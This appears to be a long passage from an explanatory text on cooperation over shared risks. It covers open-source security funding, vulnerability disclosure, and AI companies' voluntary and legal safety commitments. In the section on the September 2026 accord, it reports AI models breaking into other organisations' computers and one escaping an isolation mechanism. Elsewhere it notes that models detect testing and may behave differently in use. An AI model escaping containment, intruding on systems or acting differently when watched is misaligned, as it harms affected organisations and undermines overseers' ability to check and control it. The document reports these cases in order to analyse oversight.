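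Trellis' opinion article *A reckoning with reality* (2025) mainly blames weak design, arguing that regulation, legal duties and financial returns drive banks' decisions more than voluntary principles do. The alliance let banks choose which sectors to target first and report on themselves, and its penalties were clearer for not reporting than for missing targets. More specific promises seem to have worked better. Kacperczyk and Peydró cite research showing that banks with explicit policies to stop financing coal lent less to coal companies. Anyone can check whether a bank has made a new coal loan, but few outsiders can verify the estimates behind an emissions target for a whole loan book.

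Stricter rules would still have left the alliance with two problems. American banks had threatened to leave in 2022 over rules much milder than fines, and borrowers could go to lenders outside the alliance. Sastry and colleagues cite research on a US Justice Department campaign that forced large banks to stop serving industries prone to fraud and money laundering. The companies those banks dropped borrowed the full amount elsewhere.

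## Repairing software the whole world uses

Hospitals, banks, websites and armies run many of the same programs, so a single flaw can expose them all at once. A company that helps repair the programs it uses protects itself as well as other users, but companies have left much of the work to others.

Much of this software is open source, so anyone may read, use and change its code without paying. Volunteers or small non-profits maintain many of the most important programs. Suppose a full-time maintainer costs $200,000 a year and would save each of 1,000 companies $5,000 a year by preventing break-ins. Together the companies would save $5m, but any one that paid alone would lose $195,000, so most leave the paying to others. Only a company that would save more than $200,000 has reason to pay alone.

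Attackers also target overworked volunteers. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer discovered a back door in a widely used compression program, hidden there by somebody who had spent about two years winning the trust of its maintainer.

Governments both repair flaws and exploit them. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government secrets and intercepts foreign communications, knew of a flaw in Microsoft's Windows for years without telling the company. After somebody stole the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. Two months later, attackers used the stolen tool against computers that lacked the fix, and British hospitals had to turn patients away.

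### Telling the maintainer first

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maintainer privately and publishes the details after the maintainer has released a fix. The finder usually sets a deadline, often 90 days, to keep the maintainer from ignoring the report. The maintainer confirms the flaw, tests a repair and sometimes warns a few large users. Everyone who knows about the flaw agrees to an embargo, which means staying silent until a set date.

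A fix protects only those who install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw. Microsoft released a fix for another Windows flaw in October 2008, and within a month a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, was spreading through machines without the fix. One security firm estimated in January 2009 that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked it.

### The Conficker Working Group

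The Conficker worm gave its unknown author control of millions of computers. Each infected machine checked 250 internet addresses a day for new instructions. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the addresses, so they could list them in advance and register or block them before the author could use them.

The security firm FireEye had recently tried this against another network of hijacked computers. It held the criminals off for about two weeks, but then it could no longer afford to register the addresses, and the criminals regained control. At an assumed $8 an address, registering 250 a day would cost $730,000 a year.

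In January 2009 Microsoft asked Neustar, which ran addresses ending in .biz, for help against the Conficker worm. Neustar asked ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, to waive its fees, and ICANN agreed. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, ICANN had never received such a request. The core of the working group fighting the worm met in Atlanta in February. Verisign, Neustar and Afilias controlled the main international address endings, security firms and academics analysed the worm, and Georgia Tech, a university, stored the data as a neutral party.

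Each participant had something to gain. Microsoft wanted to protect its customers, and security firms gained publicity and data they could sell. The group had no penalties; as one member said, "we couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". But members could see every day whether the listed addresses were blocked, the kind of regular monitoring Ostrom found in successful forest groups.

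The author responded with a version that would choose from 50,000 addresses a day, starting on 1 April 2009. The addresses had 116 different endings, most of them managed by national registries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade more than 100 of these registries to cooperate. A year's addresses would have cost $146m at $8 each, so the plan depended on registries working for free. Most cooperated, though a few said their laws did not allow it. The work also had to be very accurate, because blocking 99.9 per cent of the addresses would still have left 50 open every day.

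China's authorities quickly agreed to block addresses ending in .cn, but they kept their own data, and sharing it with the Americans caused conflict. The US government contributed less than members had hoped. It funded some of the research, and an FBI agent attended the Atlanta meeting, but staff from its computer emergency team did not join the mailing list until mid-March. One member described the government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". Members also complained that officials took information, gave little back, and presented the group's research in classified briefings without credit.

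The review judged that the group had kept the author from using most of the infected computers. In March, mistakes left a few addresses open and the author upgraded some machines, but on 1 April the group blocked every address and nothing happened. The group failed to clean up the infected machines, and at least five million remained infected. Nobody had identified the author.

These verdicts come from interviews with 15 of the group's members, who also commented on the draft. The group probably did make the network much harder to use, but it was not the only reason no major attack came. Blocking addresses could not stop infected computers from connecting directly to each other, and on 8 April the author reached some machines this way. The author used them only for spam and fake security products, which suggests a desire for money more than destruction.

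Members also doubted that volunteers could do this repeatedly. Many worked nights and weekends, and they recommended hiring two or three staff. One member said there was "no chance" the group could have handled two such threats at once, and that "one of them would have gotten past us."

### What companies paid after Heartbleed

On 7 April 2014, the maintainers of OpenSSL, an open-source program that encrypts traffic for many of the world's websites, disclosed a flaw called Heartbleed, which could expose passwords and other private data. The flaw had been in the software for two years. OpenSSL had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations, according to TechRadar's *Tech giants spend big to avoid another Heartbleed*.

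The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports the open-source system Linux, had to repair its own servers too. Its staff then proposed a common fund, according to the foundation's *Never Let a Good Crisis Go to Waste*. Within three weeks of Heartbleed's disclosure, a dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, had each pledged $100,000 a year for three years to the Core Infrastructure Initiative. The Los Angeles Times' *After Heartbleed, tech giants team up to fund open-source projects* (2014) put the first commitments at $3.9m or more. The Linux Foundation (2014) announced that five more backers joined in May, and the total reached $5.4m, according to eWEEK's *Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed*.

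The companies and the foundation shared control of the money with a steering group that included developers. An advisory board of outside specialists included the security expert Bruce Schneier and a MacArthur Foundation official. OpenSSL received money for full-time developers and an audit.

For the backers, $100,000 was a tiny expense, and each could have lost far more from another Heartbleed, so they were like the large company that gains even if nobody else pays. But by 2015 the fund had only about $5.5m for three years, or about $1.8m a year, for all the projects it supported, according to Silicon UK's *Linux Foundation's CII Continues To Fund Open-Source Security Efforts* (2015). Thousands of companies that relied on the same software paid nothing.

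The money clearly gave OpenSSL more staff. The effect on security is harder to measure, because auditors who look harder find more flaws, which can make a program look worse as it becomes safer. The fund also reached only projects that its backers recognised as critical. In December 2021 a severe flaw emerged in Log4j, a small logging tool that volunteers maintained and a vast number of companies used.

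### Giving defenders stronger AI first

AI models can now find software flaws that people have missed for years, and attackers can use these models too. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. The organisations included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered up to $100m in credits for using the model and $4m in donations to open-source security groups.

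Early access gives defenders a head start, but a private company chooses who gets it. Large American firms were well placed to join. A small foreign supplier may run the same software but not learn of a flaw until the fix is released.

Finding flaws faster also creates more work for maintainers. Suppose a volunteer team can repair four flaws a month and AI-assisted researchers report ten. After two months, 12 reports are waiting, and a new one will take three months to reach the front of the queue, about as long as the usual disclosure deadline. After a year, 72 are waiting. Credits for an AI model help reduce the backlog only if the model can also write reliable repairs, and someone still has to check them.

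A US executive order of June 2026 provided for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A clearinghouse can combine duplicate reports, rank them by danger and send them to whoever can fix the flaw. This could save maintainers some of the sorting, but a central list of unrepaired flaws would be extremely valuable to a spy. Unless foreign companies can see who has access to the list, they may hesitate to report flaws to a government that also exploits them.

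### The PHP fixes that leaked

In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, were preparing to fix two critical flaws. Researchers had reported them after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The embargo was due to end on 22 October.

On 20 October an anonymous post about the flaws appeared and then vanished, but screenshots were already circulating. A security firm then publicly confirmed the flaws. In *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, Daubois (2026) blames several people who chose not to wait. PHP released its fixes a day early. The rumours were right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about most of the details that website owners needed to protect themselves.

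An embargo is more likely to fail as more people learn of the flaw. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 18 per cent with 20 people and 87 per cent with 200. Warning more website operators would protect more of them on the day of release, but it would also make an early leak more likely.

The leak does not explain every attack. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports the first attempts on 17 October, three days before the anonymous post, and mass activity soon after the fixes. SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation as of 26 October, but *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) describes an exploit severely damaging servers in early November. Researchers can count attempts much more easily than successful break-ins, so the extent of the damage may take longer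 to establish.

Ferreira also reports that a small team of maintainers had known about the bug for two years. They may not have realised how dangerous it was, but disclosure deadlines are meant to prevent such delays.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each company's researchers had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that help to keep the internet secure. They made the discoveries independently, while testing unreleased models. Because the flaws are mathematical, maintainers cannot repair them with an ordinary update, and users have to replace the affected methods. The companies recommend post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The US standards institute NIST adopted these standards to withstand future quantum computers.

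Anthropic (2026), which published the joint statement, says the two companies promptly told the US government about the findings and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and have restricted access to the findings. They also now plan to switch their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

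The public first heard of the discoveries from the government on 2 December, when the NSA and two other US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call the same day (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

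Because of the timing, many people confused the undisclosed findings with Anthropic's separate research on possible weaknesses in post-quantum methods, published on 30 November. Officials had not said whether the undisclosed findings only weakened some methods or broke them completely. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, describes how speculation grew more dire without that information, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days.

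There is a good case for withholding the methods, because publishing them would help attackers long before everyone could change their systems. But secrecy loses value with time. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others may too. If five other groups each had an independent one-in-five chance of finding them within a year, there would be a 67 per cent chance that at least one would succeed. Those groups also know from the announcement that there is something to find. Spies can also record encrypted messages now and read them later, so each year of delay exposes more old secrets.

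### Who decides and who can check

| Case | Who knew before the public | How the public learned | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, 2014 | The finders, OpenSSL and a few companies | An announcement with a fix | The flaw and the fix |
| PHP, 2026 | The finders, PHP's security team and some security firms | A leak, then early fixes | The flaws and the fixes |
| Cryptography, 2026 | Two AI companies, the US government and Britain's cyber agency | Official warnings without details | Whether a service has adopted the newer standards |

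With Heartbleed and PHP, the people who found the flaws and those who maintained the software set the timetable, and anyone could eventually examine their work. In the cryptography case, two companies and one government decided together. The NSA had a conflict of interest, because a weakness that endangers American networks may also help it read foreign messages. No public evidence shows that it has used these findings, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

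Other governments also want early notice. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours. The European Union now gives manufacturers 24 hours to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. These rules help officials warn potential victims, but they also give more agencies a chance to exploit a flaw before there is a fix.

Britain learned of the cryptographic discovery from the United States through classified channels. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms. He referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. A second government's confirmation is fairly good evidence that the weaknesses exist, but Britain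 is a close US ally and learned of them from Washington. Governments that Washington has not briefed must trust the public statements or search for the weaknesses themselves.

Independent specialists could normally help the public judge, but Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that academic cryptographers have mostly kept quiet and that, as far as he understands, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. NIST issued one short statement, which named no algorithms. That left the NSA as the most useful source of technical information, although many cryptographers distrust it. In 2013, leaked documents strengthened suspicions that the agency had planted a weakness in a NIST standard, which NIST later withdrew.

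The companies could publish a digital fingerprint of their sealed findings. If they later released the findings, anyone could use the fingerprint to confirm that the text had not changed, though checking whether the findings were correct would take longer. A panel of cryptographers from several countries could check them before the release, but giving the panel access would increase the risk of leaks.

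People who use up-to-date phones and browsers will mostly receive the newer standards automatically, and Whitehouse said these standards already protect about 70 per cent of British internet traffic. Older equipment is harder to change. Conficker kept reinfecting hospital machines after technicians had cleaned them, partly because the machines' owners had not installed fixes properly. Owners of older equipment most need to know which algorithms to replace first, and the companies and governments have not told them.

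## AI companies' safety promises to governments

Leading AI companies largely decide for themselves how to test new models and when to release them. Since 2023, governments have tried to influence these decisions mainly by asking for voluntary commitments. The companies have made three sets: to the White House in 2023, to the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026.

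| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies by July 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | 6 companies |
| Main promise | Test models, protect them from theft and report on their risks | Publish limits on acceptable risk and stay within them | Set up four layers of internal and outside checks |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 | None at signing, then 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
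| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody, though companies must publish their plans | An auditor that each company hires |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

### The eight commitments of 2023

The Biden administration announced the first safety commitments in July 2023, less than eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions to check whether the companies had kept their promises.

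| Commitment | What companies promised | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Have staff and outsiders look for dangerous behaviour, including help with weapons or hacking | 3 |
| Sharing information | Tell governments and other companies about dangers and attempts to get round safeguards | 4 |
| Protecting model weights | Guard the numbers that make up a trained model against theft | 3 |
| Outside reports of flaws | Reward people who find weaknesses | 2 |
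| Labelling AI content | Develop ways to recognise AI-generated sound and images | 4 |
| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 |
| Research on social risks | Study harms such as bias, and protect privacy and children | 4 |
| Wider benefits | Support work on problems such as climate change, and teach people about AI | 3 |

At first the commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, so a company whose models trailed the leaders could sign without having to do anything. In September the White House changed this for new signatories, whose commitments covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The companies promised to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but that did not cancel the companies' promises.

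### What the scores mean

Wang and colleagues looked for evidence in documents that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. A company got one point for each question if its documents showed it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent.

Apple scored four points out of 30, or 13 per cent. It got none of the three points for protecting model weights, which covered cybersecurity, detecting disloyal staff and limiting access to the weights. If Apple already did all three and published proof, its score would rise to seven out of 30, or 23 per cent, without any change in how it protects its models.

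A score of zero can mean either that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publishing evidence. The 2023 commitments required companies to publish information only under the public reporting heading, which covers seven of the 30 questions. On the other 23, a company could in principle have kept every promise and still scored zero. Secrecy is easiest to justify for the security of model weights, because describing the defences could help a thief.

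Companies did worst on this commitment, averaging 17 per cent. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI together earned about eight of the 48 points available, and the other 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 mostly use other companies' models, so they had fewer weights to protect, and the researchers recommend writing commitments to fit each company's business.

High scores also need careful interpretation. The six top companies all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, and each scored at least 60 per cent. These companies had the most staff working on safety, and some had published test results before they promised anything, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 in March 2023. The scores describe what companies disclosed, so they cannot show whether companies acted because they signed or would have done the same anyway. The researchers suggest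 that companies report within six months on what they have done to meet each promise, and especially on what they changed because of it.

### Limits on risk at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 had more international support. The first 16 signatories included the main American developers, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, France's Mistral, China's Zhipu and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia and three other companies joined later, but DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, did not.

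Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a plan for managing severe risks, before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and say what it would do if a model crossed one. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not reduce the risk enough. Companies could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

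The deadline seems to have prompted several companies to act. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in the week before the Paris summit opened, and xAI published a draft. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks during 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, also found 12 companies with published policies that year, all among the 20 signatories. The other eight had apparently not published the main document they had promised.

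The frameworks were also weak on the central promise. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded 12 of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Most companies had not stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, or defined which model abilities would make them pause development. A low score does not prove that a company breached the Seoul commitments, because the criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, which allowed companies to describe their thresholds in words.

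A dispute over Google shows how hard it is to establish that a company has broken its promise. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but published a report on its safety tests only weeks later. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking the promise it made at the AI summit in Seoul to be open about its testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The Seoul text did not say how soon a company had to publish, and the summit's hosts had not given anyone the job of settling such disputes.

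### The accord of September 2026

Before AI executives met President Trump on 29 September 2026, several companies had admitted that their models had got into other organisations' computers. Anthropic had reported four such cases, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents during testing (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

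Meta's Mark Zuckerberg drafted the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’* that the idea for the accord grew out of a conversation with the speaker of the House of Representatives at a state dinner the week before. Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support among the other guests. Meta, Nvidia, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch and both companies had signed earlier commitments in 2023 and at Seoul.

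The one-page text calls for four layers of checks:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. This covers hacking and biological and chemical threats, and the company should keep its models from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
- **Internal monitoring.** A dedicated team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
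- **An outside auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- **Board review.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

OpenAI's experience shows why a company might need all four. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), OpenAI disclosed that the model behind a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. Under the accord, the monitoring team should look for such failures in the controls, the auditor should test the repair, and the directors should make sure managers don't delay it.

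Several layers of checks add much less protection if they miss the same faults. Suppose the controls, the internal team and the auditor each miss one dangerous fault in five. If they miss faults independently, fewer than one in a hundred will get past all three. But if the team and the auditor rely entirely on the records that the controls produce, they may miss exactly the same faults as the controls, and one in five will still get through.

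Deutscher notes that the signatories had already adopted several of these practices, so the outside auditor and the board committee may be the accord's main additions. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

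### What the auditors can do

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the six companies met the government's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance (White House, quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post).

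These dates make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the audit is good. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and they are due to start a month before the companies must have the standards that an audit would presumably use. The phrase "minimum internal standards" could also allow each of the six companies to write its own.

The published terms don't define the auditors' powers. An auditor might see only documents, or it might test unreleased models, read incident logs and interview staff in private. The terms also leave open whether an auditor may publish its findings, warn the government of a danger, or object to a release. Auditors report to the board committee, so a company could keep a damning report secret.

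It is just as unclear how independent an auditor must be. A company could apparently hire a firm that also sells it consulting or advises it on how to pass the audit. American law restricts such arrangements for auditors of listed companies' accounts, and a public board inspects their work. No comparable body supervises AI auditors.

When a company pays its auditor directly, the payment can distort the auditor's findings. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit than auditors chosen by the factories, and the factories they audited polluted less. AI companies could do the same by paying into a common fund that assigns auditors. This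 would work less well at first than it did in Gujarat, because methods for measuring smoke are much more settled than methods for judging whether an AI model is safe.

The government's AI task force has told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on AI risk, including how to control models and hold developers accountable (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027, soon after the companies' last deadline. If it then recommends a law, firms will have a stronger reason to take their audits seriously.

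### Testing models before release

Governments can also test a model themselves. Britain founded an institute for this in 2023, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give its American counterpart early access to their models. An executive order by President Biden also required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump ended that requirement on the grounds that it was unnecessarily burdensome.

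The Trump administration changed course after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved able to find thousands of unknown software flaws. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government assess their models before release. On 2 June Trump signed an order creating a wider voluntary scheme, set out in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

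The NSA runs classified tests of how well models can attack computer systems and decides which are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether an unfinished model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, such as critical infrastructure operators, get it. The government and the developer choose those partners together. Under the order, none of this can be used as authority for a compulsory licence.

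An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted to cut this to 14, according to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm. If a new model would bring in an extra $10m a day, a 14-day delay would cost the company $140m, a 30-day delay $300m and a 90-day delay $900m. The cost is lower if the company would have spent that time on its own tests anyway, but a competitor that skips the scheme avoids the delay.

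Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations expects the leading American companies to take part, if only to avoid stricter rules (quoted in PPC Land, 2026). Craig McDonogh, a consultant, objects that careful companies will receive the government's endorsement while careless ones decline without penalty. Chinese developers will not submit their models.

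The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the order creates substantial government infrastructure even though participation is voluntary. A later administration could make the tests compulsory much faster than it could create them from scratch. Outsiders currently know little about how the tests work. The White House finished the framework on 3 August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that in late August the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.

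The benchmarks measure only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not qualify for the scheme. Vinh Nguyen, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, adds that a model that looks harmless by itself may become dangerous once connected to other software. Testing before release is also difficult because, according to Bengio and colleagues, models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently in real use.

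### From promises to laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns much of the Seoul promise into a legal duty. Developers of the most powerful models must write, publish and follow their own safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500m. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1m for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

New York's RAISE Act sets similar duties, with a faster deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1m for a first violation. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

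| Law | In force | What the largest developers must do | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Disclose any use of outside assessors |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | No yearly audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Duties similar to California's | Yearly audit from 2028 |
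| European Union, AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | Outside evaluation in most cases for companies that follow the code of practice |

The federal government may stop the states from going further. President Trump signed an executive order against differing state AI laws in December 2025, and in March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress override those laws.

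The EU's AI Act sets general duties for companies that sell the most advanced models in Europe, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, many of them academics, to lead the drafting. Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, led the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final code was published in July 2025.

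The developers knew the most about their own models and would have to apply the rules, so they had separate workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a non-profit that monitors lobbying, complained that this gave the developers more influence than other participants. But officials and independent experts wrote the text, so it was harder for one company to shape the code than it was for Zuckerberg to shape the 2026 accord.

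Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must obey the AI Act whether or not they sign. Those that sign have a clearer way to show that they comply, while the others must show it by different means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Meta still has a reason to manage its models' risks, because the act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher.

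### Who pays the outside checkers

Non-profits test models, propose methods for auditing them and criticise companies that fall short. METR, for example, measures how well models can carry out long tasks by themselves. It depends mainly on donations and does not charge AI companies for evaluations, so it does not risk losing a paying client. But companies have given it free access to models and computing credits, and they can still give it little time for testing or refuse it access. In 2025, METR had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 model before its release.

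Companies also help fund evaluators directly. In 2023 members of the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropists started a fund of more than $10m for independent safety research. For-profit firms are entering the business too. AIUC, a start-up, has published a standard for AI safety audits, developed with AI companies and more than 250 executives from large corporations. If auditing grows quickly under the accord and the Illinois law, the companies being audited will probably provide most of the money.

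Critics need less access and can more easily avoid company money. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose largest gift came from a cryptocurrency founder, grades companies on their safety practices, and none scored above a C+ in 2025. These grades rely largely on public information, so they have the same problem as Wang and colleagues' scores. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to rely entirely on faith in institutions and calls for verifiable evidence. Companies could provide some of this evidence without revealing their secrets, for instance by letting an auditor publish what it tested and whether the model passed.

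### Whether voluntary promises help

Governments can get voluntary promises much faster than they can bring laws into force. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. The White House got its first seven signatures in 2023, within months of deciding it needed them, and the 2026 accord took about a week. Governments can also correct promises quickly, as the White House did in 2023 when it changed which models the commitments covered.

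Lawmakers can also copy companies' promises into law. Companies first agreed at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, and California and the EU later required them to. By then the companies had written frameworks, so they could hardly claim that writing them was impossible. McDonogh predicts that other voluntary practices will also become legal requirements, especially if a model released without government testing causes harm.

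But companies can easily claim to have kept vague promises. Wang and colleagues had to write their own tests because the 2023 text did not define what would count as keeping a promise, and the dispute over Gemini centred on the same problem. Without penalties, companies also still have a reason to free ride. A company that delays a release for safety may lose customers to a careless one that doesn't, and under all three sets of promises the careless company would suffer at most some damage to its reputation.

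The evidence that promises delay laws is mixed. In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, voluntary action can weaken the demand for regulation, and Basu describes the 2026 accord as making self-regulation the federal government's official response to a series of safety failures. AI executives and investors were also among the largest donors in 2025 to a political fund aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times, which may make the threat of federal regulation less believable. But companies' promises did not satisfy lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois, who later wrote much of the same content into law and added fines. The federal administration opposes strict rules, so Congress might not have passed a law even without the companies' promises.

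## AI companies' promises to themselves and to each other

AI companies also make safety promises that no government asked for. A company may expect to be tempted to neglect safety when a profitable model is nearly ready and a competitor is about to release its own, so it tries to limit its choices in advance. It can publish a safety framework that requires stronger safeguards as its models become more capable, or adopt a legal form that makes directors weigh a public mission against profit. It can also cooperate with competitors so that it loses fewer customers by being careful.

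### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments, in September 2023. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to adopt a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft. It called these sets AI Safety Levels. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic originally promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

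Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better filters for dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons. The company switched on its third level of safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, although it had not established that any model needed them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. It explained that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove the risk was high. It had supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models appear before they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments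 and competitors to act too, but with uncertain results it had only a weak case for asking them to.

A single company might also be unable to build the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which judged that protecting a model's weights against the most capable national spy agencies was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

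| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause training | Delay only under two conditions that Anthropic's leaders judge |
| Plans for stronger safeguards | Requirements, mostly undefined at the higher levels | Public goals that Anthropic may miss |
| Reports on risk | No regular schedule | Every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

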